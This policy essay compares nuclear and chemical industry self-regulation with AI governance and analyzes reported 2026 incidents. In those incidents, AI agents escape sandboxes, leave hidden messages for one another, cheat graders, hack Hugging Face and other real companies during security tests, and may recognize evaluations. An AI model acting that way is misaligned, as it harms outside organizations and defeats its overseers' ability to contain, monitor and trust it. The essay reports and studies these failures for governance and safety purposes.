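In August 2010 INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical reactor had produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and now produced about 91%, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. He said the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

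These are large improvements, but they do not show how much INPO contributed. As with aviation's safety team, there is no comparison group, because every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Three Mile Island also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The figures mostly measure reliability. A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably well run, but meltdowns are so rare that nobody can estimate their probability from such a record.

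Peach Bottom is better evidence than the averages, because one can trace how INPO's complaints led to a shutdown and then to dismissals. Officials also think highly of INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that its reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, called INPO a "great success" as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted some inspections as too lenient and asked whether an organization can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

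### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

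The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to join a program called Responsible Care. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices rather than results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

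King and Lenox tested whether the program worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Then they measured how much each company improved from year to year.

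Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly. After the program began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, allowing for differences such as size, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so an association could have made the program look like a success by citing only the overall trend.

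King and Lenox were careful not to conclude that membership made companies worse. In their main test, the gap was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. The safer conclusion is that the program did not speed up its members' progress.

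Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in other ways that affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods used regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow may be more likely to join Responsible Care, but the pressure should not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. Any change in Louisiana is therefore more likely to come from membership. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

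The exact figure is uncertain. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make cleaning up another much cheaper, which may often be wrong. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction on average, and found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution per employee in only some of its tests. But neither version found evidence that the program made the average member cleaner.

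The program seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the method.

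A possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbors. Companies may have learned from one another mainly where they themselves stood to benefit.

### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked whether members kept their promises. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, asked 192 member plants nine questions by phone about their policies, which the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its test in 1998, just a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*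 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

In 2002 the association approved a requirement for certification by independent auditors, which began in 2005. It also replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system", it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the program achieve its promise.

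The evidence since then is disappointing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Members may already have made the safety improvements that were worthwhile for them. It probably also matters that the auditors certified a company's management practices, which can be excellent even when its targets are modest.

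### Why INPO had more power

INPO sent experts into every plant, while Responsible Care mostly relied on companies to report on themselves for its first 15 years or so. INPO could also penalize bad results through higher insurance premiums and the threat of action by the NRC, the regulator that King and Lenox, quoting Rees, call the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The two organizations also had different purposes. INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power. The chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it could improve the industry's reputation through publicity without reducing pollution. The association had many more companies to watch, about 160 by 1996, whereas INPO in 2010 had 26 utilities, whose chief executives could fit in one room.

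Finally, chemical companies compete for customers, whereas government regulation limited competition between utilities when they founded INPO, so a utility had little to lose by showing another how it ran a reactor.

Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. But the certification studies suggest that independent checks achieve little if companies that do badly face few consequences.

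### A nuclear-style institute for AI

In October 2026, Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are also "hostages of one another" and should learn from the nuclear industry before they lose their credibility in an accident. Simpson, Ortega and Trager had already used nuclear power and aviation in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) to argue that voluntary industry bodies can put companies' expertise to good use. AI now has several such bodies. A report on AI security by the research organization RAND includes, among its possible models, an industry consortium that certifies its members.

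Companies can be "hostages" of one another in two ways, and the difference is important. If an accident at one company would discredit them all, each has a reason to make the others more careful, as the utilities did. But Bhardwaj also warns that when one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This is the "race to the bottom" that Amodei described, and INPO never had to stop such a race among the utilities.

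It is also unclear how far AI developers share a reputation. A reactor accident can lead a government to close every reactor in the country, but after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing new models. A much worse accident might change that, but the industry would then be founding its institute after the disaster, as the utilities did.

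The most serious objection is that AI developers are direct rivals. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic the way utilities inspect one another, they might see unreleased models, training methods and launch plans. The German carmakers got into trouble partly for sharing less than this. Oil companies faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Reilly said his commission might propose a version of INPO for them, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). But drilling technology varies more between companies than reactor technology does, so inspectors might have exposed trade secrets. Executives would also have needed assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims.

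Rivalry matters even more if the institute can stop a company from releasing a product. In its first 15 years, INPO sometimes persuaded utilities to close a plant or delay its opening until they had resolved a safety problem, according to World Nuclear News. These interventions were much narrower than an output agreement, since each applied to one plant and ended when the utility fixed the problem. An AI institute could similarly ask one developer to hold back a model until it passed a test. But OpenAI could win customers if an institute it helped to run delayed a model from Anthropic, so Anthropic would have good reason to distrust the verdict. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, worries about the opposite, that the big American developers would love to stop competing with one another and have found a story that might let them.

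These problems do not rule out joint safety work, as the airlines' incident sharing shows. An AI institute could employ permanent inspectors instead of borrowing them from competitors, and it could share lessons without naming the company involved. Peer pressure is also easier than it was in the chemical industry because there are only a few frontier developers. But the institute's inspectors would know less about what to look for than INPO's did. INPO mostly spread practices that some plants had already mastered, while no AI developer has yet mastered the control of highly capable models.

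Developers would also need to fear the consequences of a bad inspection. The White House accord of September 2026 commits AI companies to internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) objects that the accord has no effective means of enforcement. In that respect, the accord is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

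Even in nuclear power, new companies are reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which has Sam Altman's support, hoped to join as early as 2026. An adviser to another company, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit fully before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and Nieh justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is risky because the industry built that culture under a regulator that could close its plants.

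An antitrust waiver alone would not provide the missing enforcement. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict how severely competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint code, so a waiver might allow an AI institute to impose tougher penalties. But they conclude that "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, should impose the penalties, because companies might use them to gain an advantage over one another. This risk increases the more directly the members compete.

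## Whether one AI developer can make its own model safe

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Meta's models were involved in a similar breach, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). These incidents are a good test of the comparison with Boeing's door plug because OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what went wrong and what they could have done about it.

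### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was measuring how well they could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies of the model, called agents, were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to be able to access the internet or communicate with one another.

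Agents had found ways around both restrictions in May, while OpenAI was still training its new research models. They left messages for one another in a shared software service so one could continue where another had stopped. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

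In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to delete the messages, but the leaders handling the crash did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack until July 20. The immediate harm was limited, but Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

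OpenAI had at least three ways to prevent the attack or cut it short:

- It could have run the test with the safeguards it gives its customers. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more.
- It could have monitored the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before they act. OpenAI already did this for much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
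- It could have acted on the warnings in May and June.

The estimate for the monitors may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behavior during the investigation. Still, none of these precautions required help from a competitor. OpenAI had about six weeks' warning but, like Boeing with its removal instruction, did not grasp how serious the problem was. State officials also treated the incident as OpenAI's responsibility. CyberScoop reported that fifteen attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

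### One tester, several developers

The Google and Anthropic incidents had a simpler cause. Both companies used Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills before release. In one test, Irregular asked models to break into a made-up company in an environment that was meant to be closed. But the environment had internet access by mistake, and the made-up company had the same name as a real website.

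Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. It stopped after determining that the companies were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the companies suffered no damage and that it did not consider this misalignment, the field's term for a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and felt it did not have to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them in September.

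Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, each with a different model. Anthropic had told each model in its instructions that it had no internet access. In each of four runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but continued. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

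Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked for internet access before the tests and watched the logs during them. It also found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is what the critics ask of a manufacturer. Boeing also had to answer for its supplier Spirit AeroSystems' work.

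Even so, one company's disclosure helped its competitors discover a fault at a supplier they shared. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, although the earliest of the three cases dated from April. On July 27 Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular says all the affected developers knew by the end of the month. This is a strong argument for sharing incidents, and it did not require any company to promise to delay a product.

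Such faults are hard to find without a reason to look. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* estimates that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

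Irregular now wants the industry to discuss standards for internet access during tests. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so a common standard would probably help. But each developer could also have set its own requirements when it hired Irregular.

### How much Anthropic improved its models

By November, Anthropic had a model that was much less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Opus 5.5, another recent model,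 did so in 3.3%.

This is good evidence for the critics, because Anthropic cut the rate by more than 90% between two versions of its own product without any promise from OpenAI or Google.

Mythos 5.2 still used something from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these scenarios, which matters because developers run their models so often. Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006 test runs. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, since companies do not normally weaken their sandboxes on purpose. But Anthropic can only make this behavior rarer, and has no equivalent to Boeing's checking that every door plug has all its bolts.

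### Why a model has no full specification

A door plug has a drawing, a fixed number of bolts and a simple visual inspection that can be done before the wall panels go on. A general-purpose AI model has nothing comparable. A developer can write some requirements, such as never using a password without permission. But people use the same model to write software, draft contracts and ask about their health, and nobody can list every situation it will meet or the right response to each. Developers therefore can't write the complete list of requirements that the aircraft software standard DO-178C depends on.

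Developers also do not write a model's behavior line by line. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model attempts a task many times.
2. A grader, usually a computer program, scores each attempt.
3. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

If the model cheats and the grader misses it, training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found this had happened during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high score. As training went on, agents tried more often to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment.

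The agents also rarely gave up. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about the test online and inferred that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

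The agents also did not all behave alike. Some refused to take part, and one described the others' conduct as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to attack a real company but did so after a different agent messaged it to go ahead. A developer that had tested only a few agents might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

Developers and commentators disagree about whether the main failure was in the test environments or in the models. Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, but concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* also argues that attempts to play down the misalignment miss the point. In *OpenAI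 Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger thezvi argued that better infrastructure would not be enough as models improve. He wrote that developers would have to fix the training itself, and added, "We do not know how to do that."

The comparison with Boeing depends partly on whether one developer can make its own model safe. Engineers know a good deal about isolating and monitoring computers, so a developer that neglects this work resembles a manufacturer that leaves out the bolts. But training a highly capable model to stay reliably within its permissions is an unsolved research problem.

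The operational explanation explains much about the 2026 incidents, since ordinary precautions would probably have stopped most of them. But it is incomplete, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind today, but that this may not be true of stronger models. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks and to distrust unauthorized instructions, though it warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

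### Models that may recognize a test

Unlike an aircraft bolt, a model may behave differently when it appears to be under test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

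The 96% figure makes good test results, including Anthropic's own, harder to interpret, although it does not measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. From the percentages alone, some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect a model that was better at recognizing tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

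Mistaking the real world for a test is also dangerous. Mythos 5 did real damage because it treated the real internet as a simulation. Part of its reasoning was that the computers' clocks showed 2026. More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize, but they may also make it more likely to mistake a real company for part of a test.

Outsiders can help with some of these problems, as in two cases where the developer did not need a rival's consent. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a method that lets outside organizations test a private model without revealing their questions, so that developers cannot use them to prepare later models. This makes the scores more trustworthy but does not stop a model from recognizing a test. OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days to study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents'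 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

### Refraining and solving

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that a maker should not release a product until it can show that the product is safe. Aviation follows this rule, as the long delay of the 737 MAX 10 showed.

AI developers can wait too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. Sam Altman said, "I think it is a good time to slow down", in an interview that thezvi quotes. A developer can also hold back part of a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity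 and biology, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

However, a rule about release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from a model that OpenAI was using only for research. The critics' principle must also cover training and testing. A developer that cannot contain a model should stop running it, even if no customer will ever see it. OpenAI has moved in this direction by expecting staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

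So a developer can refrain alone, but that does not mean it can solve the technical problem alone. If it stops training a dangerous model, it prevents that model from doing harm but still does not know how to build a safe one. The critics sometimes confuse these two claims when they say that each company can simply make its product safe. The companies make the opposite mistake if they treat an unsolved research problem as proof that they cannot refrain on their own.

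Nobody has shown whether one company could solve the problem alone. Cooperation would probably speed up the research, because a good training method or a report of a failure is useful to every developer. OpenAI published the patterns of misbehavior it found, and Anthropic reviewed its own tests and urged other developers to do the same.

Developers would not learn how to train a safer model from an output agreement, but the agreement might give safety research time to catch up, which Amodei wants. One developer can also give its own researchers more time by stopping, though this would hurt its business, and it cannot make other developers stop. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, will soon be as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face. The case for an agreement therefore depends mainly on what competitors would do while a careful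 company waited.

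## What slowing down alone costs an AI developer

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop and wait if its safety work fell behind. Five months later, Amodei signed the petition for tools to pace the whole industry. In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot made one of its models worse at hacking without asking any rival to do the same. The disadvantage of acting alone was very different in the two cases.

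### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. The first version, from September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of model capability would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor. The October 2024 version kept the commitment but said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another leading developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

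Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates the steps it will take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It wrote of the industry-wide steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
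- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Waiting puts Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage in both situations, because either nobody is close behind or everybody else is being careful too. The promise does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic can go ahead in that case, but it must publish its reasoning. If the reasoning depends heavily on the risks other companies already pose, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

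Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. And a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND had concluded, for example, that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

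According to the policy, if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Only this last argument could justify an agreement between competitors. A promise from OpenAI would not make Anthropic's tests more conclusive, and help against state hackers would have to come from governments. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had on its own introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs". So it gave up the promise before it had become too expensive to keep. But if Anthropic no longer expected to keep the promise, it was better to admit this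 than to keep the old wording.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took a much harsher view. On November 18 it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center charged that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

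Anthropic announced and explained the change to its pledges on the day it took effect, so the signers' complaint that it had "quietly" weakened them is unfair. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* makes the better argument that when a company loosens its commitments, it can develop AI faster, which gives its rivals a reason to loosen theirs. Anthropic treats its competitors' speed as something it has to adapt to, but it is one of the leaders, so they have to adapt to its speed too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

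Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His account supports both Anthropic's claim that the pressure is real and the charge that Anthropic gives in to it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors and current misuse. Her criticism is relevant here because a company can usually correct ordinary errors in its own product whatever its rivals do.

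### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its files and run it on their own computers. Moonshot cannot recall those files or easily monitor how people use them.

During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

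Moonshot then measured the effect by giving the model a short hint and the source code of programs with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model from another Chinese developer, scored 85.7% on the same test. So Moonshot gave up first place to a direct rival. But it probably lost few customers, because most people who use a coding model do not need it to break into software. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the released model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6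 Astra at 58.2%. These scores do not show whether the other version would have coded better, but the released one was still competitive.

The public did not gain much either. An attacker who wants a free model can download DeepSeek's. And although Moonshot limited the increase in hacking ability, K3.1 Pro is still far better at it than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, Moonshot can release a more dangerous model whenever its competitors do. The promises to delay in Anthropic's revised policy also depend on what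 competitors have.

Moonshot may not have made this decision entirely freely. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools for finding software flaws. Even so, Moonshot held back one dangerous ability without a promise from DeepSeek or anyone else to do the same. It could do so because few of its customers wanted that ability, whereas a company that pauses training also holds back new abilities that its customers do want.

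### A race with one winner

The fear that competition will make AI developers careless is older than today's AI companies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned it into a mathematical model:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
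3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

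Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *e* × *s* to it, since winning is worth something only if the AI works. But the team also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the risk balance when

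*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But with two teams and *e* = 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero, so the model does not predict that competition always leads to disaster.

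More surprisingly, the teams take greater risks when they know one another's capabilities. The leader then needs only to stay ahead of the second-place team, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is far ahead can be very careful, which resembles Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead. But leads are often small, and in the two-team case with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, knowing one another's capabilities raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%. AI companies therefore have a reason to be careful about telling one another how close they are to their next model, but they can still share information about accidents, since a company can describe a failed safeguard without revealing how fast it is progressing.

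Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to be more careful than they would be at equilibrium. Antitrust law could make some of these remedies harder for competing companies to adopt.

The model depends on a single decisive prize. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, considered a race that may never end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They wrote that customers, courts and regulators give AI companies reasons to make safe products, as they do in other industries, but that these reasons appear weaker for AI. Customers find it hard to judge whether an AI model is safe, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A company might then prefer to be careful only if its rivals are careful too.

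They identified five conditions that make this kind of cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company does not lose much if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company does not gain much by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

They used "cooperation" to mean that each company develops AI responsibly, expecting the others to do the same. This does not require a contract. They proposed correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. A company could do all of this without promising a rival that it would delay a release.

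Askell and colleagues also acknowledged weak points in the race argument. Being first may not be much of an advantage, they wrote, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They said they were analyzing "more pessimistic scenarios", not making a prediction. They warned that treating companies as though they care only about profit may lead them to behave that way.

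In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a race to the bottom is unlikely, according to a published summary. If two companies cut safety to almost nothing, even the winner will probably end up with a disaster. Both would do better, for example, by choosing at random which of them drops out or by enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. Armstrong's model includes part of this reasoning, since winning is worth less when safety is low. But Ord's argument is about very low levels of safety. A company might still cut its precautions enough to be dangerous, particularly if it thinks the risk is small.

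In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unsure whether a company may morally build a dangerous technology because it expects to do so more safely than its rivals. But he argued that a company that does so also has a duty to do everything it can to "change the circumstances". If he is right, Anthropic cannot use the race as an excuse unless it is also trying hard to end it. Amodei's call for a slowdown is evidence that it is trying, though he made it while the company was preparing to sell shares. The sale raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

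### Two firms that choose care or speed

A simpler example shows when a company needs its rival's promise. Suppose two AI companies each choose care or speed. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If one is fast and the other is careful, the fast company earns 80 and the careful one earns 20. Speed also adds a 10% chance of an accident, and the company at fault bears the loss. If an accident costs that company 400, the added risk costs it 40 on average.

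| | A's earnings before accidents | If the firm at fault loses 400 | If the firm at fault loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A fast, B careful | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| A careful, B fast | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both fast | 50 | 10 | 40 |

When an accident costs 400, A earns more by being careful, whatever its rival B does. If B is careful, A earns 50 by being careful and 40 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 20 by being careful and 10 by being fast. The same is true for B, so both choose to be careful without an agreement. This is how Sacks and other critics think the industry should work.

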